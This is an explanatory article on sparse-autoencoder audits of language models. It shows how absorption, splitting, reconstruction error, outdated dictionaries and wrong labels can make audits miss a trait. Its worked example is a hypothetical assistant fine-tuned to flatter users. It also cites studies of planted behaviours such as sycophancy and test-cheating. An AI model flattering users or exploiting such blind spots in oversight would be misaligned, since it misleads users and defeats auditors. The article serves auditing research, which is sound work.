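# How feature absorption, feature splitting and wrong labels make sparse-autoencoder audits miss or misread model traits

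## How a sparse-dictionary audit works and where a trait can be lost

A sparse-dictionary audit looks for a language model's traits in its internal activity. A trait is a lasting tendency acquired in training, such as flattering the user, favouring one country in policy discussions or cheating on programming tests. Auditors also look for traits by talking to the model, but its answers may not reveal a trait even when they ask about it, and the trait may appear only in situations they never thought to try. Auditors get around these problems by reading the internal activity with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few units from a large learned set, the dictionary. Each unit has a short label, and the auditor checks which units are active and reads their labels.

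The method is appealing because the auditor does not have to guess the trait beforehand. But any sign of the trait must pass through several processing steps before the auditor sees it, and each step discards some information.

### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer the token has a list of numbers, often thousands long, called its activation. The activation holds the information the model has computed so far about the token and its context, and later layers use it to compute the next token.

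Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails because single neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web-page requests and Korean text. The paper's suggested explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features (properties such as "this is Korean") than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. The directions overlap a little, which does limited harm as long as only a few features are present at a time. If this is right, the units worth finding are these directions.

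A sparse autoencoder tries to find them in two stages. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes how strongly each unit, or latent, fires:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some designs small positive values too. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one direction $d_i$ for each latent, plus a constant:

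$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average over a great many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of latents, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, penalized the total strength of the firing latents, while McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, penalized the number of latents that fire. Neither loss contains a term for matching the features that the model really uses. Accurate and sparse reconstruction is a proxy for that, and a dictionary can achieve it without matching those features.

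A dictionary of three latents is enough to show how an audit can lose a trait. Suppose each activation $x$ has two numbers, and the latents have the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ for the user's own writing, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ for praise and $d_3 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ for refusals. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction and sets any score below 0.5 to zero. There are no bias terms, and each active latent adds a sparsity penalty of 0.2.

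A token with a good deal of praise has the activation $(3, 2)$. Its three scores are 3, 2 and −0.2, and only the first two latents fire. The reconstruction, $3(1,0) + 2(0,1) = (3,2)$, is exact, so the loss of 0.4 comes entirely from the two active latents. A token with only faint praise has the activation $(3, 0.4)$. Its scores are 3, 0.4 and −1.48, but only the first latent fires, which gives the reconstruction $(3, 0)$. The squared error is 0.16 and the active latent adds 0.2, so the loss is 0.36. If the praise latent had also fired, at 0.4, the reconstruction would have been exact but the loss would have been 0.40. Training therefore favours keeping the praise latent off for the second token. The praise is still in the model, and later layers can use it, but no latent registers it.

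A dictionary's width is the number of latents it contains, here three. Its L0, which measures sparsity, is the average number of latents that fire on a token, here 1.5 over the two tokens. Templeton and colleagues built dictionaries with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million, each with an L0 below 300. The people who train a dictionary choose its width and largely control its L0, so neither is a finding about the model.

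Many papers use "feature" both for the dictionary's units and for what the model itself is supposed to represent. McDougall and colleagues call the units latents and keep "feature" for the second meaning. A latent may capture a feature fully, partly or not at all. For example, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other latents cover the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". Someone who labelled the first latent "apostrophes" and concluded that a text had none because that latent didn't fire would miss these.

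Bricken and colleagues applied sparse dictionaries to a single-layer model in 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues applied them to small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters the same year. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied them to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Auditors without the means to train their own dictionaries now mostly download them. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, with dictionary widths from about 16,000 to 1 million. The interpretability company Goodfire has released dictionaries for two of Meta's Llama models, and the one for Llama 3.3 70B covers layer 50 and has an L0 of 121. These dictionaries were made for the published models, so if someone has since trained a model further, its dictionary predates any traits that the further training added.

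### A constructed example: the flattering model

The model described here is hypothetical. We stipulate its properties, so we can say for certain when an audit has gone wrong.

A developer fine-tunes a chat assistant on conversations in which users gave the highest ratings to admiring replies. Afterwards the assistant praises any work the user shows it, good or bad, whether it is a short story, a poem, a business plan or code. Inside the model, a direction for praising the user is active while the assistant writes these replies. The auditor knows none of this and has to find out what changed.

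In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained real models of this kind to compare auditing tools. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, in a set of 56 models. The settings of their dictionary tool show concretely what an audit involves.

### The audit as a chain

The auditor first runs the model on a set of prompts and records one activation per token at a single layer. Sheshadri and colleagues used 50 general investigation prompts and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. The later steps use only these activations, so the audit can miss a trait that appears only on other prompts or is readable only at other layers. For example, if no prompt shows the flattering model a piece of the user's work, there may be no praise to record.

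The encoder then turns each activation into latent strengths, nearly all of them zero. The audit loses the reconstruction error at this step, because the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ belongs to no latent and so has no label. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave as much as 35% unexplained.

Even a sparse code is too much to read across thousands of tokens, so auditors rank and filter. Sheshadri and colleagues kept the 50 strongest latents at each token. The dictionary's L0 is 121, so a cut like this would remove about 70 firing latents from an average token. A language model then discarded latents marked as low-level or syntactic and scored whether the remaining latents at each token had a common theme. Tokens with low scores were also discarded. This is reasonable because incoherent tokens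 probably reflect noise, but a single praise latent among unrelated latents looks much like noise too. Such filters also depend on the labels, so a bad label can remove a latent before any auditor sees it.

The auditor then interprets each latent through its label, a single phrase that stands in for the latent's whole pattern of firing. A language model usually writes this phrase from sample texts on which the latent fires. The phrase may leave out texts on which the latent fires weakly, and it may not describe what the latent does to the model's output. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, treat automatic labels as hypotheses that need checking. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, class a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected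 texts that make the latent fire. They class it as moderately supported if it predicts firing on new texts, including texts where the latent should not fire.

The auditor then has to form a hypothesis about the model from the labels, which is the step that relies most on judgment. Labels describe topics and phrases, whereas a trait is a disposition to act. Templeton and colleagues found latents connected with deception and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies differs from telling them. Similarly, a praise latent might fire because the user pasted in a glowing review, whether or not the assistant is a flatterer. Several latents may also suggest different hypotheses, and an auditor who settles on one drops the labels that do not fit it. Willison, in a note also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, picks out three latents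 from that work, for sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise and "yeah, me too" empathy.

Finally, the auditor tests the hypothesis against the model's behaviour. For flattery, a simple test is to show the assistant a good poem and a bad one and compare the replies. The test can confirm or refute the hypothesis if the prompts bring out the behaviour, but traits the auditor never hypothesised go untested.

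### Three tools for checking a hypothesis

Besides conversation, auditors have three ways of checking what a latent or direction has to do with a property.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, such as flattering and non-flattering replies. If the probe can tell them apart but the supposed flattery latent does not activate, the information is in the activations and the latent misses it. Training a probe requires examples of the property, so the auditor must already suspect flattery. The probe also shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

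Ablation means switching off a latent or direction and watching what changes in the output. When Cunningham and colleagues removed their apostrophe latent, the main effect was to make the model less likely to write an "s" next, as one would expect after an apostrophe. The way of making the edit matters. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing only the decoded part and leaving the reconstruction error in place:

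$$x' = x + W_{dec}(f' - f)$$

Here $W_{dec}$ is the table of decoder directions, and $f'$ is the list of latent strengths after the edit. In the three-latent example, switching off the first latent on the token $(3, 0.4)$ gives $(0, 0.4)$, which keeps the faint praise. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction would give $(0, 0)$, which removes the praise too. The auditor would then wrongly attribute the loss of praise to the first latent, which represents the user's writing.

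In steering, the auditor adds or strengthens a direction and watches how the model's behaviour changes. According to United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, holding the sycophantic-praise latent at five times its normal strength produced exaggerated flattery. This is good evidence that the direction can cause flattery, but much weaker evidence that the model flatters people without steering.

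### Missed traits and misread traits

An audit can miss a trait or misread it. It misses the trait when no relevant latent reaches the auditor, so the result looks the same as it would for a model without the trait. It misreads the trait when the auditor sees a relevant latent but takes it for a sign of something else.

A missed trait is harder to recover from than a misread one. Suppose the auditor of the flattering model notices a latent labeled "literary criticism" and wrongly concludes that the developer trained the assistant to discuss books. The auditor can test that conclusion, because an assistant trained to discuss books should still give a level-headed opinion of a business plan. When this one gushes over the plan, the auditor knows that something is wrong. A missed trait gives the auditor no such prediction to test. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue on general grounds that inactive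 latents don't show that a trait is absent, because both splitting and absorption can leave a latent inactive while the information is present.

The table shows five faults introduced into the flattering model one at a time, with everything else working properly. The entries are illustrations, and some of the faults have stronger evidence than others. For absorption, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letters of words in *A is for Absorption*. They found that a latent for "starts with S" did not activate on the word "short", where a latent for that particular word carried the first-letter information instead. Extending this to flattery is an inference. They also found separate latents for capital and small L, a split they consider fairly harmless because both latents are easy to recognise.

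| Fault | Step where it strikes | What happens in the flattering model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absorption: a specific latent takes over part of a general one's job | Encoding | The latent for praising the user fires on replies about stories and plans. On poems it is silent, and a poetry latent carries the praise. | Missed for poems, or misread as an interest in poetry |
| Feature splitting: a wider dictionary has several narrow latents in place of one | Encoding, then ranking | Praise for code, praise for stories and praise for business plans each have their own latent, and each fires rarely. | Misread as unrelated small habits, or missed if each falls below the cut |
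| Reconstruction error: the dictionary leaves part of the activation out | Encoding | Mild praise runs through every reply, too faint for any latent to fire. | Missed |
| Dictionary older than the trait | Before the audit begins, with effects at encoding | Fine-tuning created a direction that no latent matches. The nearest old latent tracks polite customer service. | Missed, or misread as good manners |
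| Wrong label | Reading, and any filter that uses labels | The right latent fires strongly, but its label is "book reviews". | Misread as a topic, or missed if a filter removes it |

Any fault in the table can leave the auditor with no sign of flattery, and that result alone doesn't show which fault caused it. The faults need different remedies. Relabeling takes little work and fixes the case in the last row, but it can't help in the third, where there is no firing latent to relabel. A wider dictionary may recover some of what a small one leaves out, but it may also split a single praise latent into several. The faults can also occur together. If fine-tuning adds a direction that an old dictionary lacks, part of the new activity may end up in the reconstruction error while the rest activates an older latent with a misleading label.

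## Feature absorption: why a general latent stays silent on particular cases

Feature absorption can keep a latent silent on some of the cases its label covers. A latent labelled "praise for the user's work" can be right every time it fires and still miss one kind of praise, because a narrower latent that fires there already carries the praise direction along with its own. An auditor will probably infer that the model is praising the user when the general latent fires and isn't when it is silent, but the second inference is wrong in these cases. The loss itself rewards this arrangement, so absorption isn't caused by poor training, and a dictionary that minimises the loss more successfully may show more of it.

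### Why the loss rewards a gap

Absorption requires two features, one of which implies the other. For example, every token of the word "short" starts with S, but most tokens that start with S belong to other words. Chanin and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. They prove that a dictionary can lower its loss by encoding the parent feature in the child's latent, so that the parent's latent need not activate when the child is present.

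Suppose the model represents the parent with a direction $p$ and the child with a direction $c$, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation is $p + c$ when both features are present, $p$ when only the parent is, and zero when neither is. It is never $c$ alone. The dictionary has one latent for each feature, with encoder directions $e_1$ and $e_2$ and decoder directions $d_1$ and $d_2$. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the child's latent has taken over:

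$$e_1 = p - \delta c, \qquad e_2 = c, \qquad d_1 = p, \qquad d_2 = c + \delta p$$

Each latent's strength is again the dot product of the activation with its encoder direction, or zero if that is negative. When only the parent is present, the strengths are 1 and 0 and the reconstruction is $p$, as it should be. When both features are present, the strengths are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

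$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The reconstruction is exact for every value of $\delta$, because the child's latent adds back whatever the parent's latent no longer contributes. The silent praise latent in the earlier three-latent example left a small reconstruction error, but here there is no error, so no measure of reconstruction quality can detect the change.

The sparsity cost does change. If $P_{both}$ is the probability that both features are present and $P_{parent}$ the probability that only the parent is, the expected total strength of the two latents is

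$$S(\delta) = P_{both}\,(2 - \delta) + P_{parent}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, by $P_{both}$ in all. As long as the child ever occurs, the cheapest value is $\delta = 1$, or full absorption. With $p = (1, 0)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, the two extremes look like this:

| Activation | No absorption ($\delta = 0$) | Full absorption ($\delta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent only, $(1, 0)$ | Parent's latent fires at 1 | Parent's latent fires at 1 |
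| Parent and child, $(1, 1)$ | Both latents fire at 1 | Only the child's latent fires, at 1, with decoder direction $(1, 1)$ |

Absorption still lowers the penalty when decoder directions have a fixed length. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow from 1 to about 1.41, and a longer direction lowers any latent's penalty by letting it fire less strongly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing dictionaries, notes that the standard design prevents this by fixing the length of every decoder direction. With the length fixed at 1, the child's latent has to fire at about 1.41 to rebuild $(1, 1)$, which is still less than the total of 2 from two latents firing at 1 each. A penalty on the number of firing latents also favors full absorption, because the count drops from two to one, but partial absorption doesn't lower this penalty.

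The proof follows the loss along a single path through the possible weights. It doesn't show that training will take that path, so Chanin and colleagues ran an experiment to test this.

### A dictionary with four features

They built artificial activations from four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature was present in 25% of the activations and each of the other three in 5%. They trained a dictionary with four latents on 100 million of these activations. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly.

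In the next version of the experiment, the one change was that the second feature, still present in 5% of activations, now appeared only when the first was also present. The first feature's latent kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the second feature was there, and the second feature's latent took on a mixture of both directions. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

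The parent is present 25% of the time and the child 5%, so the parent's latent misses a fifth of the parent's cases. Its precision (the share of its firings that are correct) is 100%, but its recall (the share of true cases on which it fires) is 80%. Someone who judges the latent by the examples on which it fires will see only correct ones. The decoder direction looks right too. The remaining sign of absorption is in the encoder, which has acquired a negative component along the child's direction. Chanin and colleagues suggest that such a mismatch between encoder and decoder might help detect absorption, though it could have other causes.

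Two variations show what happens when features are less tidy than this, as real ones are. In one, the parent's strength varied slightly from case to case. When parent and child both had strength 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1. With the parent at 0.9, its latent fired at 0.12, and with the parent at 0.75, its latent didn't fire at all. The child's latent added a fixed 0.78 of the parent's direction each time, and the parent's latent supplied any remainder. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

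In the other variation, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. In those cases, a child's latent that always adds the parent's direction reconstructs the input incorrectly, so absorption increases reconstruction error. Absorption was only partial, and the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present. So absorption can occur even when the child sometimes appears without the parent, but it is weaker.

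Absorption also doesn't require a penalty on latent strength. Some dictionaries instead set a fixed limit on how many latents may fire, a design known as TopK. The same pattern appeared in a test with 12 features and an average limit of two latents per activation. When one latent stays silent, the dictionary can use another to reconstruct something else.

### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues studied a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set of public dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. They chose a spelling task because the right answer is certain for every word. Each prompt showed the model a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, and looked for the latents that matched the probes.

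In one dictionary for layer 3, with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. Yet, as mentioned earlier, it does not fire on "short", although the probe detects the S there and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of "short", and anyone reading its examples would label it as a detector for that word.

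Latent 1085 points only slightly in the direction of the S probe. Their cosine similarity is 0.12, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. That is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity to the probe. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

Two ablations then showed that the model uses this contribution. Chanin and colleagues measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Switching off latent 1085 on "short" reduced this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. But the model could have been working out the letter from something else that latent 1085 encodes, such as the word's meaning. To test this, they removed the component along the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated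 the ablation, so that switching off the latent now took away everything except the S information. The effect disappeared, which showed that the small component no label would mention was the part that mattered for spelling.

Chanin and colleagues also switched off the latent for a word's first letter and switched on the latent for another letter. The model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off a latent that is already silent has no effect, but they didn't test whether absorption was the cause.

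### Measuring how often absorption happens

To measure how often cases like "short" occur, Chanin and colleagues first had to decide which latents should fire for each letter. They trained classifiers that could use only a few latents, adding latents one at a time. They counted a latent as one of the letter's main latents if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. This rule keeps a harmless split, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L, from counting as absorption.

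They then collected the words whose first letter the probe classified correctly but on which every main latent was silent. For each word they estimated the effect of ablating each latent. A word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent. The absorption rate for a letter is

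$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words with the letter that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

They chose the thresholds by inspecting the data but judged the exact values unimportant. For instance, any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well.

The metric deliberately counts only clear cases, so it misses several kinds of absorption. Partial absorption never counts, because the metric excludes words on which the main latent fires even weakly. The metric can also miss cases where two latents share the parent's direction, because neither may have the required lead. It stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so ablating a latent at the original word has little effect, even if that latent has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues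 therefore regard their rates as underestimates.

Karvonen and colleagues revised the metric for SAEBench so that it covers all layers and partial cases. They replaced ablation with a calculation of how much each latent contributes along the probe direction $r$. For a word that the probe classifies correctly, let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ the total contribution of all other latents that point in the probe's direction:

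$$M = \sum_{\text{main}} f_i\, d_i \cdot r, \qquad A = \sum_{\text{others}} f_i\, d_i \cdot r, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

The score applies if $M$ is less than the activation's component along $r$, and otherwise it is zero. A dictionary's absorption score is the average over all correctly classified words. For a word like "short", where the main latent does not fire, the score is 1. In the artificial case where the parent's latent fired at 0.22 and the child's latent supplied the other 0.78, the score would be 0.78, whereas the original metric would record no absorption.

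In the revised metric's published settings, any latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, however small the contribution. When many latents fire on each word, some will align slightly with the probe by chance, and their contributions add up. The metric also doesn't measure whether the model uses the information. Its scores are useful for comparing dictionaries but can't be compared with the original rates. SAEBench plots 1 minus the score, so a high point on its charts means little absorption.

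On both metrics, absorption becomes more common as dictionaries get wider and as L0 gets lower. Chanin and colleagues found it in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000. Absorption worsened with width in all the designs, though only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn general and specific latents in nested groups. It also worsened in Gemma Scope dictionaries as their width rose from about 16,000 to 1 million.

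A low L0 more strongly favors using fewer active latents per input, and a wide dictionary probably has more narrow latents that can absorb a general one's direction. But greater width also improves reconstruction and makes individual latents easier to label, so an auditor who picks a dictionary by those two measures will tend to pick one with more absorption.

Raising L0 would give the auditor fewer gaps but more false alarms. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in high-L0 dictionaries had good recall but poor precision, meaning they also fired on many words that began with other letters. The best L0 also differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest values.

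### Overlap, and other reasons for silence

In real dictionaries, absorbing latents also fire outside the parent's cases, although the word "child" suggests that they cover a subset of them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 of the SAEBench dictionaries and found 7,067 latents that had absorbed a first letter. Each fired on some tokens where the letter's main latent did not, and about half of the tokens they fired on didn't begin with the letter.

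In one dictionary, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens. Other latents had absorbed the letter on 486 of them, and a single latent accounted for 306 of those. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere, including in "RestController" and "isStatic", and only 56% of its tokens begin with S. The two latents overlap on tokens that begin with "st", and there the dictionary uses the more specific one. The proof by Chanin and colleagues assumes strict nesting, but real cases are usually less tidy. An absorbing latent may therefore look quite separate from its parent, and an auditor who searches only obvious subtypes could miss it.

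The loss can also be spread across many latents. In a dictionary with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, Zhang and colleagues found about 79 absorbing latents for a typical letter, and the top 26 accounted for half of the absorbed tokens. Most of the absorbing latents were for single words or word stems, often with their translations, such as "home" and "hogar".

Their other main result is that absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that a letter's main latent missed across the 36 dictionaries. The share was much higher, between 50% and 71%, in the wider TopK dictionaries at low L0. Elsewhere, the usual problem was that the dictionary had no proper latent for the letter or that the model represented the letter only weakly. Weak representation was the problem in a group of 243 Indonesian verbs that the probe classified correctly but the main latent missed, of which only 6 were absorbed.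 So when a probe finds a property and the matching latent is silent, the auditor can't attribute the silence to absorption without also finding the latent that has taken over.

### Sensitivity: testing latents without a list of concepts

Both absorption metrics need a property whose true cases someone can list, and most latents don't correspond to one. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to test any latent that fires often enough. They collected 15 short texts on which the latent fires and asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. They didn't give the language model a label for the latent, because an inaccurate label could lead to unsuitable texts and make a good latent look unreliable.

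They applied the test to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 1 million latents. Of the 2,061 latents they could assess, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning a language model could use the latent's label to predict quite accurately which texts would make it fire. Yet 82 of these, about 6%, fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. The two measures can disagree because the interpretability test uses mainly random texts and texts on which the latent fires, so it seldom includes a text that fits the latent's label but doesn't make it fire.

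A low sensitivity might only mean that the language model had written poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues asked human annotators, who didn't know where each text came from, to compare texts with a latent's real examples. Of the 62 generated texts on which the latent had failed to fire, the annotators rated 79% indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of held-out real examples. They rated only one of the 62 unrelated. They weren't simply being generous, since they rated every text written for a different latent as weakly related or unrelated.

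Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider, from an average of 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000 latents to an average of 0.85 to 0.87 for those with 1 million. The decline remained after adjusting for how often latents fire. Smaller dictionaries of seven designs, this time including Matryoshka, showed the same trend. At a given width, dictionaries with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity.

These averages probably overstate how sensitive the latents are. Tian and colleagues could test only latents that fired on at least 15 texts in 2 million tokens and still fired when those texts were cut short. This removed 51% of the latents they sampled from the narrower dictionaries and 79% from the widest, and the rare or context-dependent latents that dropped out may well be less reliable. The method can also understate sensitivity. Eight of the well-scored latents had a sensitivity of zero, and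 for three of them this may be because the generated texts opened with the crucial words, which gave the latent no preceding context.

Absorption is one possible cause of low sensitivity, and if it were an important one, we would expect sensitivity to decline with width, as it does. But the test doesn't identify causes, and it can also give an absorbed latent a high score, because it detects gaps only within the range of the latent's examples and absorption can remove an entire category from that range. If a praise latent never fires on poems, for example, its 15 examples contain no poems. The language model is instructed not to introduce kinds of variation that the examples lack, so it won't write any poems either. The latent then fires on nearly all the texts it writes and scores close to 1.

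### Absorption in the flattering model

Suppose the auditor of the hypothetical flattering assistant trains a dictionary on the assistant's own activations, from conversations in which users often share poems. Every reply about a user's poem contains praise, and praise also appears in replies about stories, code and business plans. "Responding to the user's poem" therefore implies "praising the user", just as "short" implies "starts with S". If the dictionary adds the praise direction to its poetry latent, it can represent both features with one fewer active latent on every token where the assistant is responding to a poem.

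With full absorption, the praise latent does not activate on poems, and the poetry latent represents the praise as well. The poetry latent's examples all come from conversations about poems, so it gets the label "poetry", which is accurate but omits the praise.

The auditor's conclusion depends on the prompts. If the only creative work in them is poetry, no praise latent appears and the auditor misses the trait. A poetry latent is expected in a reply about a poem, so it raises no suspicion. If the prompts also include plans and code, the auditor finds the flattery but reports that it doesn't extend to poems. A developer relying on that report might correct the model's behaviour on business plans and leave the rest alone.

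Ablation can mislead the auditor further. Switching off the praise latent during a reply about a poem changes nothing, because the latent wasn't firing, and this seems to confirm that the reply doesn't involve flattery. Switching off the poetry latent makes the reply noticeably less warm. The auditor may then conclude that the model is fond of poetry, mistaking a tendency to flatter for an interest in a topic.

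The second ablation from the spelling experiment would settle the question. The auditor would train a probe on flattering and non-flattering replies to find a direction for praise, remove that component from the poetry latent, and then switch off the rest of the latent. If the reply stayed just as admiring, that would show the praise component was responsible for the admiration. But an auditor would have such a probe only if they already suspected flattery.

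The example assumes that praise accompanies every poem. If the assistant praised only half of them, a poetry latent that always added praise would be wrong for the other half, and absorption would be weaker. The topic latents most likely to absorb a trait are therefore those for topics where the model displays it most consistently. The risk also depends on the conversations used to train the dictionary. If the dictionary was trained before the model acquired the trait, its training data did not contain this link between poems and praise.

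The audit can also fail when the latent fires only weakly. In the artificial experiments, a parent feature that varied in strength led to partial absorption, and its latent fired at about a fifth of its normal strength. Praise also varies in strength, and a praise latent that fired that weakly could easily fall below a cutoff like the one in AuditBench.

### From letters to traits

The direct evidence for absorption concerns spelling. Chanin and colleagues argue that absorption matters wherever latents are used to track behaviour such as bias or deception, but they didn't test such latents. First letters are convenient to study because nobody disputes whether "short" begins with S, and because a simple prompt makes the model use that information. Identifying exactly which tokens in a reply are flattering is much harder.

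There are some signs of absorption in features for topics and categories, which are closer to traits than letters are but still aren't dispositions to act. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a general latent for ratings and rankings that seems to have lost some of its role to a latent for university rankings. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts in GPT-2. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports absorption as a central problem in dictionaries designed to learn hierarchies. It distinguishes a hard form from a soft one, in which a strongly firing child latent weakens a parent that still fires, much like the partial absorption in the artificial experiments.

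Research on safety-relevant behaviour has so far given only hints of absorption. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks a direction for refusing requests into several latents for apologies, polite phrasing and hedging. The dictionary explained only half of the variance in the activations, and the paper names splitting and absorption as risks to its reading of individual latents but does not measure either one.

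The closest evidence to the flattery example comes from Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. They had three Qwen3.5 models write a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of 1,400 requests, and picked the latent whose strength differed most between the two on average. This latent clearly affects behaviour, since strengthening its direction in the smallest model turned 87.7% of independent answers into sycophantic ones. But in individual pairs, it was among the 50 latents that differed most in only 47.7% of pairs in the smallest model and 78.0% in the largest.

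Even the best single latent for sycophancy, which had a demonstrated effect on behaviour, wasn't prominent in a large minority of cases. In the smallest model, it was missing from the top 50 in more than half of cases. An auditor who relied on it would miss many sycophantic answers. Topic latents may have absorbed the feature, since the requests ranged from bad plans to false factual claims. The feature may have split, or the model may represent giving in to a false claim and excusing bad conduct as different features. The latent could also have fired in both answers of a pair and so shown little difference. Deciding between these explanations would require examining the pairs in which the latent did poorly and checking whether another latent supplied its direction.

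The main reason to expect absorption in traits is that the derivation doesn't depend on spelling. It requires a general feature with its own direction, a more specific feature that nearly always occurs with it, and a reward for using fewer latents. All dictionaries of this type reward using fewer latents, and a trait that a model always displays in some context meets the co-occurrence requirement. The spelling results are also consistent across models and designs, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one dictionary.

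The likely size of the gaps is less certain. Flattery extends over a whole reply, whereas a first letter belongs to a single token, so a praise latent that is silent on some tokens can still fire on many others. Zhang and colleagues, who also looked at word lists such as weekdays and months, found that a general latent missed most of a narrower concept in only 1.5% to 22% of the pairs they compared. A praise latent therefore seems more likely to fire weakly or intermittently on poems than to never fire on them. Auditors have a better chance of noticing such a latent, provided they look at weak and occasional firing before they filter it out.

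## Feature splitting: how dictionary size changes what counts as one trait

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a general latent and divide its cases, whereas absorption leaves the general latent in place but with gaps. The auditor of the flattering model might therefore find one praise latent with a small dictionary and several narrower ones with a larger dictionary. The model is the same in both audits, so the number of traits the auditor seems to find depends partly on the dictionary size someone else chose.

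### From one latent to several

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of several widths on one small model. With 512 latents, a single latent fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. One of the three fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third, which at first seemed to follow no rule, fired on strings that decode to ordinary text. The researchers thought splitting was fairly benign, since a small dictionary could summarize a large one. They also noticed that some latents merge as the dictionary grows while others split, so the pattern isn't a simple tree.

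Chanin and colleagues measured splitting in first-letter features using k-sparse probes, which are classifiers that can use only k latents. They raised k from 1 to 15 and recorded the F1 score at each step. In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 0, with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 105, the score for "starts with L" jumped when k went from 1 to 2. Latent 7112 fires on words that start with a lowercase L and latent 7657 on words that start with a capital L, so a classifier needs both to detect the letter in either case. For the letter N, a second latent made almost no difference. They set the threshold for a split at a rise of 0.03 in F1, below the jumps of 0.05 to 0.1 in clear cases. By this measure, splitting was more common in dictionaries with a lower L0.

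The method needs labelled examples of the property, and it can overlook a severe split. Suppose a property splits into $n$ latents that cover equal shares of its cases, never overlap and never fire wrongly. A probe that uses $k$ of them has perfect precision and a recall of $k/n$, so its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{n+k}$$

When a trait is split across two latents, adding the second raises the score from 0.67 to 1, which is easy to detect. When it is split across 64, adding the second raises the score by just under 0.03 and each later one adds less, so the rule would report no split.

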